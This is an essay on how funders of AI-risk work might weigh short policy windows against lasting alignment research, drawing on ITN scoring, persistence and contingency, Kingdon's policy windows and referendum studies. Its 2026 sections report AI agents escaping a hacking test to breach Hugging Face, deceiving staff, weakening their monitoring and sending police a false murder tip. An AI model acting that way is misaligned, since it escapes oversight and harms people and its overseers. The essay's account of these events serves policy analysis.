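# Time-limited policy opportunities and lasting research: how to value work on AI risk

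## What is being compared when policy work and research are scored?

Funders of work on AI risk use the term to mean the chance that advanced AI systems cause very large-scale harm, including human extinction. Alignment researchers try to reduce this risk by finding ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. People in AI governance work on the rules and institutions around the technology, such as laws, standards, treaties and companies' internal policies. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines the field as both studying and shaping these rules and institutions, so a historian of arms control and a lobbyist can both belong to it.

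Foundations and donors fund both policy work and research on AI risk, and have to choose between them. The choice is awkward because some work is useful only during a policy window, when a legislature or summit can decide something, while other work produces results that people can still use years later.

A funder might compare two grants. The bill grant pays a small team to help pass a frontier-AI bill (a law on the most capable models and the companies that train them) in a single legislative session. The team drafts amendments, answers questions from legislators' staff and finds expert witnesses. By the end of the session the bill has passed or failed, and most of the team's work is no longer useful. The research grant pays a few researchers for two years of alignment research. They might try to develop a method for detecting whether a model is hiding something from its testers, and they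 publish what they find. This work isn't tied to a vote, and if the method works, a developer might adopt it within a month of publication or long afterwards.

A funder wants to know each grant's expected counterfactual impact, which is the probability-weighted difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. For the bill grant, the funder would list the possible outcomes with the team at work, weight the value of each by its probability, do the same for a world without the team, and subtract the second total from the first. If the bill was going to pass anyway, the grant gets no credit for its passage, however good the law. If the bill was going to fail this session and pass in much the same form in the next, the grant gets credit only for the law's effects in the time between. The research grant is scored the same way, since another group may have developed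 a similar method without it. The result can also be negative, for instance if a weak law makes legislators less willing to pass a stronger one.

### A score with no date in it

Few people do that subtraction in full. A common shortcut is to rate a problem on importance, tractability and neglectedness. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, credit the idea to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it for the charity evaluator GiveWell. A close relative is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a page of career advice that uses the words scale, solvability and neglectedness and adds personal fit. In the version that Owen Cotton-Barratt made precise, the three factors multiply:

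value per unit of work = (value per unit of progress) × (progress per proportional increase in work) × (1 ÷ work so far)

The formula multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, and its appeal is that the units cancel. But none of these factors includes a date. Neglectedness depends on the work done so far, a running total that doesn't change when a legislative session ends. The formula also has no term for how long progress lasts.

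Both grants address AI risk, so a funder who scores at the level of the problem gives them the same importance and neglectedness, and any difference between them has to show up in tractability. A careful funder could split the problem more finely and rescore it every month, and would then see the bill's tractability drop to zero when the session ends, but the formula doesn't require this. MacAskill and colleagues point out a separate weakness in neglectedness, which is that a low total of past work is a reason to add more only where returns diminish. Returns may not diminish in campaigns for votes, since the effort that turns a near-majority into a majority can be worth more than all the effort before it.

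Cotton-Barratt's own derivation of the score, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows that it already accounts for time as part of importance. He compares spending an extra dollar on research today with saving it at interest for a year and then spending it. Spending it now adds *k/z* to the chance of a solution this year, where *z* is total spending to date and *k* is a constant that reflects how hard the problem looks. If *B* is the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next, the dollar is worth *kB/z*. Here *k* represents tractability, 1/*z* represents neglectedness, and *B* represents scale, so scale in this model is the value of getting the solution one year sooner.

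Cotton-Barratt extends the model to problems that other people also fund, and applies it to nuclear fusion. He assumes $5 billion a year of spending, $1 trillion a year of benefit, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as today. Under these assumptions, an extra dollar returns about $22. He thinks his simplifications usually throw the estimate off by no more than a factor of two or three.

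The single-funder comparison assumes that the funder can freely move work from this year to next, and the fusion estimate assumes that a year's head start is worth the same whenever the solution arrives. These assumptions cause much larger errors for the bill grant, because the team cannot lobby next year for a vote that takes place this year. The assumption of a constant benefit is also shaky for the research grant. At some uncertain date, AI systems will enter a critical period, when they become powerful enough that the risk either comes about or does not. Having a safety method a year earlier is worth a great deal just before that period and perhaps very little after it.

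### Sooner, or otherwise never

Cotton-Barratt's *B* measures the gain from something happening earlier than it otherwise would have. He thinks this is the normal case for knowledge, because someone would usually solve the problem later without the extra work, so that work gets credit only for the time in between. His exception is breaking a cypher to read one message, with a technique nobody expects to need again. The benefit then comes once, and there are no later uses to bring forward.

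The other kind of gain is a permanent difference, something that would never have happened without the work. Beckstead (2013) already separated "speeding up development" from "trajectory changes" in his doctoral thesis, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, works out how far apart the two can be. He draws humanity's future as a curve, with value per year on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Shift the whole curve earlier by a small time *δt* while its end date stays put. The world skips a stretch at today's level of value, *v*₀, and gains a stretch at the final level, *v*_τ. The change is roughly

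(*v*_τ − *v*₀) × *δt*

Reaching every later stage a year early is worth the same regardless of τ, the length of the future, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value. (Ord calls this shift an "advancement" and uses "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the pace of progress.) If the end also comes a year earlier, for example because progress itself brings the technology that ends humanity, the world loses the year it skipped, and the shift does harm as long as life today is worth having.

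Unlike the value of advancing progress, the value of lowering extinction risk grows with the length of the future, τ. If an intervention raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent, the expected value of the whole future rises by 1.25 percent (81/80). For a million-year future, and assuming that average value is about as large as the gap between final and present value, Ord finds that a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

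This result depends on very long time horizons. Ord applies no discount to later value and assumes that value adds up over time. If the horizon is only a century, the same formula makes the one-year advance worth as much as a one-percent improvement in survival, which is no longer trivial. The ranking is less sensitive to these assumptions than the size of the gap is.

Many differences that look permanent are only speed-ups. Ord gives the example of a scientific discovery that seems to improve every later year. If someone else would have made it later, the improvement is temporary. Agriculture transformed human life, but it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first probably only made it happen sooner. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets a stricter standard for shaping the far future. The effect must be one that could easily have gone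 otherwise, it must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and it must shift the expected value of the future in a predictable direction.

Neither grant looks strong by that standard if one considers only its product, because another legislature, or the same one later, can pass a similar bill, and another group can find a similar method. But either grant can still be valuable if its product arrives before a critical period. If a method arrives the year before that period rather than the year after, and developers use it to prevent a catastrophe, then a one-year speed-up has made a permanent difference. The same is true of a law that comes into force one session early. A grant's value can therefore depend heavily on the chance that the critical period falls within the time the grant gained, and a funder can't work out that chance from the method or the bill alone.

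### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* separates these considerations by rating a change on its significance (how much value it adds per unit of time), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on the act in question). Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, illustrates the idea with the city of Oslo. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for a single winter, but the vaccines are more significant. Stone sculptures are more persistent than snow ones. The book illustrates contingency with the glyptodonts, giant armoured relatives of the armadillo that hunters probably killed off about 12,000 years ago. Their loss is permanent, but MacAskill guesses that it was not very contingent, because other hunters would have killed them off if those hunters had not. *Jane Eyre* was highly contingent,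 since no one else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

The technical paper by MacAskill and colleagues turns this into arithmetic. Let *V* be the total value that some feature of the world contributes, given the act, and *T* the time for which the feature is present. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences the act makes to each. Then:

- significance = Δ*V* ÷ Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
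- contingency = Δ*T* ÷ *T*

Δ*V* is the product of persistence, contingency and significance. In the paper's example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. The act makes it present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 9/2, the average value over the two added periods. Δ*V* is therefore 9, which equals the sum of the values in the added periods, 1 and 8.

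Persistence times contingency equals Δ*T*, the added time, because contingency is the added time divided by the total time. If a statute stays in force for decades, but without its supporters would have passed one session later and lapsed on the same date, they get credit for one session. An easy mistake is to multiply the law's value by its whole lifetime, which would credit them with decades.

The definitions are hard to apply when an act improves a thing without prolonging it. Suppose the bill was certain to pass and the team's contribution is a stronger audit clause. The law lasts as long as it would have without the team, so Δ*T* is zero and the formula divides by zero. The clause could be scored as a separate feature. Alternatively, MacAskill and colleagues sketch a variant in which significance is *V* ÷ *T* and contingency is Δ*V* ÷ *V*, the share of the total value that depends on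 the act. In the four-period example, this gives 15/4 × 4 × 9/15, which is again 9. Significance then no longer depends on the counterfactual, but contingency is harder to estimate.

The paper also warns that when outcomes are uncertain, the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. Suppose a campaign gets cars banned from a city street. There is an even chance that the ban lasts two years and would not have existed otherwise (contingency 1), and an even chance that it lasts twenty years, of which the campaign added only two (contingency 0.1). The campaign adds two years either way, but multiplying the average persistence of 11 years by the average contingency of 0.55 gives about six. Dividing the expected added time by the expected total time instead gives a contingency of 2/11, and multiplying that by 11 years gives the correct answer of two. Grants are likely to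 run into this problem, because a change that lasts is often one that many people wanted, and such a change tends to happen without any particular grant.

Another variant adds a separate factor for the probability that the feature exists at all. This suits the bill grant, where the chance of passage is the main thing the team can influence.

MacAskill and colleagues use their factors, which include persistence and contingency, within the three-factor score rather than in place of it. The factors help estimate importance, which is the value a unit of progress brings, summed over the different features it affects. A rater who takes "importance" to mean the size of the problem will leave out persistence and contingency.

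### Short-lived and lasting work in both fields

It would be convenient if governance were the short-lived kind of work and alignment the lasting kind. The outputs do not sort that way.

| | Short-lived | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | A briefing for a summit | A statute |
| **Alignment** | A test of one model | A general method |

Delegates read a briefing before they settle a text, and few people open it afterwards, but a statute binds until a legislature amends or repeals it. A safety test of one model becomes less useful as the developer releases newer ones. A method that works across models can outlive them, unless engineers change how they build the systems so much that it no longer applies. Governance work also includes research. *Advanced AI Governance* divides the field into three kinds of work: clarifying the problem, identifying who could act and by what means, and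 making proposals. A study of how states came to regulate an earlier technology belongs to the first kind and remains useful after a legislative session ends.

The bill grant fits the table less neatly than its product does. The chance to do the work is short, but the statute may last for decades, and only the statute's duration counts as persistence. Contingency varies separately from both. A general method may stay in use for twenty years, but if it was only three months ahead of a rival group's, the grant behind it gets credit for three months. A briefing may be useful for only a week, but if nobody else would have written it, it gets credit for the whole week. That week may be worth more than the three months if it is when the delegates settle the text.

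## When do policy windows open, and how long do they last?

A funder who pays for work in a policy window needs some idea of when the window will open and how much time the team will have. The standard account is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. To find out why governments suddenly take up subjects they have long ignored, he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in US health and transport policy over four years.

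Kingdon argued that three processes, which he called streams, run mostly independently of one another. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, sets them out before applying them to AI policy. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that the government should deal with. They may notice it through statistics, the results of an existing programme, or a focusing event such as an accident. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, mostly out of public view. They drop many ideas and rework others until a few look technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. An election can change it overnight, even if nobody has learnt anything new about the problem.

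Someone then has to join the streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They often start with a proposal and look for a problem to attach it to, and they get their chance when the problem stream or the political stream changes.

Suppose an accident with a frontier model makes the news. Legislators want to do something, and the team on the bill grant can hand them a text and explain how it would have prevented the accident. If no workable text exists, legislators may hold hearings until interest fades. If the text exists but the majority party opposes regulation, the team may have to wait for an election. Strength in one of the three conditions does little to make up for the absence of another, so a funder should ask which one is missing. Another draft bill adds very little when legislators already have ten drafts and no majority for any of them.

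### Windows with a date and windows without one

Kingdon separated windows that open on a schedule from those that nobody can predict. Scheduled windows include legislative sessions, budget rounds, summits and the reviews that some laws require after a few years. A US Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Accidents, scandals and sudden changes of government open unscheduled windows. Elections combine the two, because they have known dates but uncertain results. A funder can hire a team months before a scheduled window, though political conditions may be unfavorable when it opens. Unscheduled windows mostly help teams that already exist.

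Kingdon thought that policy windows close quickly. Legislators may pass a law, even a weak one, and feel they have dealt with the problem. They may also try, fail, and move on to a subject that looks more worth their effort. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or the official who cared about it may leave.

Anthony Downs's 1972 essay on environmental politics, *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes a five-stage cycle of public attention to an issue, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts worry. Then some event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Interest then declines gradually, and in the last stage the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention. Downs gave no standard length for the cycle and did not think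 that every issue goes through it. He observed that the agencies and programmes governments create while interest is high usually outlast it, so a short window can still have lasting results.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they had very different effects on what Congress discussed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over oil-spill law, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Hurricanes did far more damage but changed federal policy less. One reason was that no organised group of specialists pressed for change in hurricane policy, whereas seismologists and engineers did so for earthquakes.

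This work is better at explaining which events matter than at predicting when they will come. A funder can still make a crude estimate of recurrence. If unscheduled windows arrive at random, on average once every *g* years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*g*)

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are the two obvious candidates for the start of such a window in US AI policy. They were about 3.7 years apart, and with *g* = 3.7 the formula gives about a 42 percent chance of another window opening within two years. But a single interval is almost no evidence. The formula also assumes a constant rate, whereas AI incidents in 2026 came in clusters, and more capable systems may well cause them more often.

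### The events that US officials noticed

Schiff's study tests how the problem stream worked for AI in its early years. He took 63 strategic documents from 2016 to 2020, mostly from the executive branch, that the US federal government had collected on its AI website. They total about 2,300 pages of reports, strategies and requests for information. He labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned, then calculated each label's share within each document so that a few very long reports would not dominate the results.

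He sorted the focusing events into two groups. "Traditional" events were technical advances, military and geopolitical developments, adoption by industry and government, expert warnings, and machines winning games. "Transformative" events were protests, scandals and disasters. Nearly 96 percent of the events in the documents were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a transformative one.

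Journalists had by then covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes, yet very few of these cases appeared in the documents. Public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. Officials mentioned ethics in 57 of the 63 documents but seldom connected it with anything that had happened.

Schiff did all the labelling himself, so his labels can't be compared with a second reader's. He also points out that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without being mentioned in agency reports. He used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland, who reserved the term for sudden, rare and harmful events. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would open a policy window by itself. Officials also have to see the accident as evidence of a problem they are responsible for solving.

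### How often a proposal became law

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin looked at the next step, from proposal to law. For a conference poster, they collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 and recorded how far each got.

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Left waiting on a chamber's calendar | 13 |
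| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. Khan and colleagues report that Congress passed or declined 4.23 percent of AI bills, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills. But their counts show 4 out of 150, or 2.7 percent, and their categories add up to only 146 bills, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

A funder could start with the 2 percent passage rate when valuing the bill grant, but that rate is probably too low for a serious bill in an open window. In August 2025, the newest bills in the set still had more than a year left in which to pass. Some proposals also become law as part of a larger bill, which a count of separate bills can miss. And the funder cares whether any adequate bill passes, which is more likely than one particular bill passing. On the other hand, the set includes almost three years of bills from after ChatGPT's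 release, when attention to AI was unusually high, and Congress still passed nothing on safety.

Khan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with twelve possible predictors of stalling. Unexpectedly, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (*p* = 0.027). They suggest that a broad coalition brings more debate. However, the usual correction for testing twelve predictors requires a *p* below about 0.004. Unless the printed value already includes that correction, the result could easily be due to chance and isn't a reason to stop looking for co-sponsors.

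### Was the window after ChatGPT too small?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argues that AI safety advocates misjudged this period by attempting more than the policy window allowed. He doubts that two years of campaigning made, say, a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, because medium-sized harms from AI would probably have raised awareness anyway.

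The campaigning also had downsides, which a funder would have to subtract from its benefits. In California, advocates lost the fight over SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, and its opponents now know each other and can organize faster next time. To justify strict rules for systems that did not yet exist, advocates had to describe vivid dangers such as AI-assisted pathogens. Some policymakers came to think this danger was closer than it was, and advocates lost credibility when tests suggested that the current risk was limited. It is also hard to win support for such rules, because they burden companies immediately, while their benefit is to prevent future harm.

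Leicht would have used the window for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and build expertise. They attract less opposition from organised groups than regulation does, and he expects their advice to be influential when the next window opens.

He concedes that his case depends on risk growing fairly smoothly. If AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, there may be no second window, and advocates should if anything have pushed harder during the first. Events in California also complicate his case. The state enacted SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, a year after SB 1047 failed. If the first campaign had done lasting damage there, a law would probably not have passed so soon. But SB 53 was less demanding, which fits his complaint that advocates asked for too much the first time.

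### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

If advocates moved too early in 2023, they might do better to prepare and wait for an accident, but Leicht warns against relying on that too in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. He compares it to France in the 1930s, which was warned by German rearmament but prepared for the wrong attack. It finished the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that the German army went around in 1940.

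Leicht first worries that no suitable shock will come. Safeguards may stop small-scale misuse, so the first people to get past them may be a determined group who do enormous harm. Near-misses seldom make national headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly for any month to look like a crisis. He also thinks people may fail to connect a harm with AI in time. A cyberattack carried out with AI looks much like the work of a skilled team, and by the time investigators discover AI's role, legislators may have strengthened firewalls and turned to other issues.

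Even a shock that everyone attributes to AI may raise the wrong issue. A deepfake that panics the stock market would bring in experts on media and platforms, and a wave of layoffs would bring in unions and employers. Leicht expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians take up positions then and tend to keep them. He recommends finding better ways to trace harms to AI and forming alliances with the groups that a different kind of shock would bring in.

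Someone who favours waiting could cite Birkland's example of an oil spill, a shock that achieved in a year what a decade of ordinary lobbying had not. Leicht accepts that shocks can do this, but he objects to strategies that fail if no shock comes, or if the shock is of a different kind than expected. For those strategies, the present window may be the best one available.

### The attack on Hugging Face

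In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got out of an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Leicht had feared that people would recognise AI's role too late, but OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach that same month, on 21 July.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most expensive and profitable systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

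However, the bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it, a small example of Leicht's Maginot problem. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Both the breach and a researcher's resignation caused alarm in the Senate. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the negotiations told Semafor his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing. Senators from both parties were also demanding information from OpenAI about the breach, according to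 ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). It is hard to know how much of September's activity the breach would have produced alone.

Despite the alarm, Congress soon ran short of time to act before the November midterm elections. On 16 September, about eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that the window was essentially shut. That day Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch under the companies' own control. He needed unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). His objection belongs to the third stage of Downs's cycle,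 when people begin to weigh the drawbacks of acting. By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that no committee would act before the election.

### Voluntary promises and binding measures

The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on frontier AI. Its commitments include internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force but leaves open the possibility of similar laws or regulations later, according to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet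 Daily News, 2026).

In October, three federal agencies published ten practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. One of the three was NIST, the standards agency that had housed the US AI Safety Institute. This partly fulfills Leicht's hopes for institutions, since officials with expertise were there to write the guidance, but they could not enforce it.

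Reports conflict about another measure, a White House statement on AI incidents that Axios covered on 9 October. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) says officials "called on" companies to disclose incidents immediately. ASPI's *Ukraine's drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026), a news digest citing the same coverage, says the administration required them to. Neither account mentions a penalty, so a funder should not count this as a binding rule.

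Some measures did impose obligations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company has to answer a subpoena, but doing so doesn't require it to make its models safer. In Virginia, the governor ordered state officials to plan for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (Blank Rome, 2026). Her directive binds state agencies, but developers can ignore its requests for information.

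California went further and passed two laws, which its governor signed in early September. They set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The July breach could at most have helped with the final votes, because California's legislators normally introduce their bills by February.

### Has attention held?

It had still held in early December, partly because new incidents kept coming to light. In October OpenAI disclosed a hack of an Australian government website and reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken its monitoring. Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for US visas and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

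The midterm elections of 3 November then changed the political stream. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so some voters may have cared much more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI.

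The breach itself was still on legislators' minds. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its founders cited the July attack as a reason for it. They want to have developers and outside experts brief Congress soon after an incident, which could help with the problem Leicht raises of tracing harms in time.

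Attention also spread to other issues. In November, during a dispute about Nvidia's chip sales to China, a scandal over the company's chief executive strengthened a push for tighter export controls, which lawmakers tried to add to the annual defence bill. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring named chip exports as the AI issue Congress might act on in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and new members taking office. If Congress did so, the first federal law to result from the autumn's alarm would have little to do with the breach.

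Congress had frontier safety proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reporting, grew out of a draft its sponsors had released in June, before the breach. The sponsors now disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Anthropic also circulated a draft that would override some state laws, including California's SB 53, and safety advocates attacked it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A law passed during a policy window can leave the rules weaker than before, so a team on the bill grant might do its most valuable work by stopping or amending someone else's bill.

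AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) reported that Congress had many bills but no clear consensus on what a law should contain. It cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

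The next openings come in early 2027. The new Congress meets in January, and a White House task force on AI has promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days of early October, or by about the start of February. Finding enough votes for a safety bill will be difficult. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If he vetoed it, supporters would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House to override him.

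## How long does a policy win last, and would it have come later anyway?

Suppose the bill grant works, and Congress passes a frontier-AI law that would otherwise have failed. To value that win, the funder needs to know how long the law will stay in force and how soon Congress would have passed something similar without the team. Charity evaluators have usually combined both unknowns into one number by assuming that a win brings a policy forward by a fixed amount of time.

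Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, did this in its report on climate charities. It estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, an American campaign group, had brought regulation of US coal plants forward by 18 months. It also estimated that an international scheme to reduce deforestation came one to two years earlier because the Coalition for Rainforest Nations promoted it. Another evaluation, of ballot initiatives (proposals that citizens put to a popular vote by petition), assumed that each one brought its policy forward by four years.

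The estimated value of a policy win is proportional to the number of years credited to it. If a rule prevents $10 million of harm a year, bringing it forward by 18 months is worth $15 million, and adding a century to its life is worth $1 billion, before any discounting. Founders Pledge called its 18-month estimate highly uncertain, and the research group Rethink Priorities warned that the cost-effectiveness of a ballot initiative campaign depends on several factors that are hard to specify precisely. Evaluators had very little data to help them choose between an estimate of four years and one of forty.

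### What happened after 800 close votes

For his doctorate at Stanford, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that US voters narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49.5 percent, since the weather or another race on the ballot could have swapped their results. If proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed look very different decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Comparing all passed policies with all failed ones would confuse the effect of the vote with the effect of popularity, because popular policies are more likely both to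 pass and to survive.

He took referendums from a subset of states, choosing those that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 percent. He then checked the legal record to see whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years.

After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly won their vote were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly lost. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a short summary of the dissertation, gives the gap as 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. Both of the funder's worries are justified, since about a fifth of the winners were no longer in force and almost two fifths of the losers had been adopted some other way, but the original vote still made a large difference a century later.

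The gap between winning and losing proposals narrows mostly in the first few years or decades, when many losing proposals pass, and then shrinks very slowly. A model with a constant decay rate fits this pattern poorly. If a gap shrank from 100 points to 40 over a century at a constant rate, it would lose about 0.9 percent of its size each year and be down to 16 points after two centuries. Freitas-Groff expects considerably more than that to remain.

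He concludes that the usual assumption of about five years is too short by more than a factor of ten, and that a narrow win probably adds at least 100 years to the time a policy is in force. The first claim is much better supported than the second. The expected added time is the gap summed over the years. If the gap never falls below 40 points in the first century, a win adds at least 40 years in that century. If half the effect is gone after about 50 years, as he estimates, and the decline keeps slowing, it adds at most about 60. Any further added time comes from after year 100, where he has no data and has to extrapolate. Even the figures for year 100 can come only from votes in the first quarter of the twentieth century, because later votes are not old enough.

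Even forty years is ten times as long as four. A defender of the convention could reply that evaluators never meant their number as a literal lifespan. They often choose a short period to allow for other things, such as the yearly benefit shrinking or another policy doing the same job. An evaluator who lengthens the period should then lower the benefit per year. Freitas-Groff accepts this and says he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 or so that his results might suggest, but he doesn't think such adjustments can bring the number down to five or ten.

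### Winning a vote and running a campaign

The 40-point gap is the effect of winning rather than losing for a proposal already on the ballot. Many supporters of losing proposals tried again. The gap is therefore the right estimate for a funder who adds money to a campaign that would try again if it failed. It is too low for a funder who starts a campaign that nobody else would run, because without that funder there would be no later attempts to subtract.

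Economists met this problem in studies of school spending. Suppose one district narrowly approves a bond for new classrooms, and a similar district narrowly rejects it but approves another two years later. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023), a methods paper on such cases, points out that a later comparison of the two districts may capture the effects of spending from both years. (*Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) also notes that most researchers handle this with an approach that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein proposed in 2010.)

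A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Let *e* be the effect of a win on whether the policy is in force much later, supposing nobody tries again. Let *r* be the number of extra later wins per narrow loss. If a win on a later attempt has the same effect as a win on the first, then

gap = *e* × (1 − *r*)

Freitas-Groff used the method of Cellini and colleagues to estimate that a successful campaign makes the policy around 60 percentage points more likely to be in force later. In the simplified formula, a gap of 0.4 and an *e* of 0.6 imply that *r* is one third, which means the losers' later wins cancel about a third of what the first vote would have achieved.

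He calls the assumption behind this fairly strong. A second win may well differ from a first, for example if the campaigners have watered the proposal down to get it through. The 60 points also apply only to a campaign that wins, so a funder who thinks the campaign has an even chance should count 30, before dividing the credit among everyone who worked on it.

### Why the gap stays open

Freitas-Groff checked whether these results arose because most of the policies were too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. He rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and used official projections of its cost or savings to the state. Neither measure predicted how persistent a policy was. When he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the gap grew, because legislators often repeal such policies.

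A policy might also create its own supporters, because people get used to it or because a group that benefits from it defends it. He found no evidence of this, or of voters changing their minds in response to a policy. He found faint signs that some policies led to further steps in the same direction or to a backlash, but he could only look for effects on the same policy. For example, he would see if a ban on one kind of cage for hens led to a ban on another kind, but not if it led to a law about pigs.

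His explanation is declining salience, meaning that people stop paying attention. A proposal usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its normal level, which is close to zero for most subjects. Few people still care enough to repeal the proposals that passed or revive the ones that failed, even if most voters would now prefer the opposite result. A small number of people can therefore decide policy for decades by choosing which proposals to pursue, whether the policies are good or bad.

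Downs's cycle of public attention, in which alarm gives way to boredom, seemed discouraging for a team trying to pass a bill, but the boredom protects the bill once it has passed. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less likely to persist if they had more news coverage before the election season or if they directly affected more people. The effect is modest, but it is a reason to expect a dull technical rule to outlast a famous one.

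### Losers who try again

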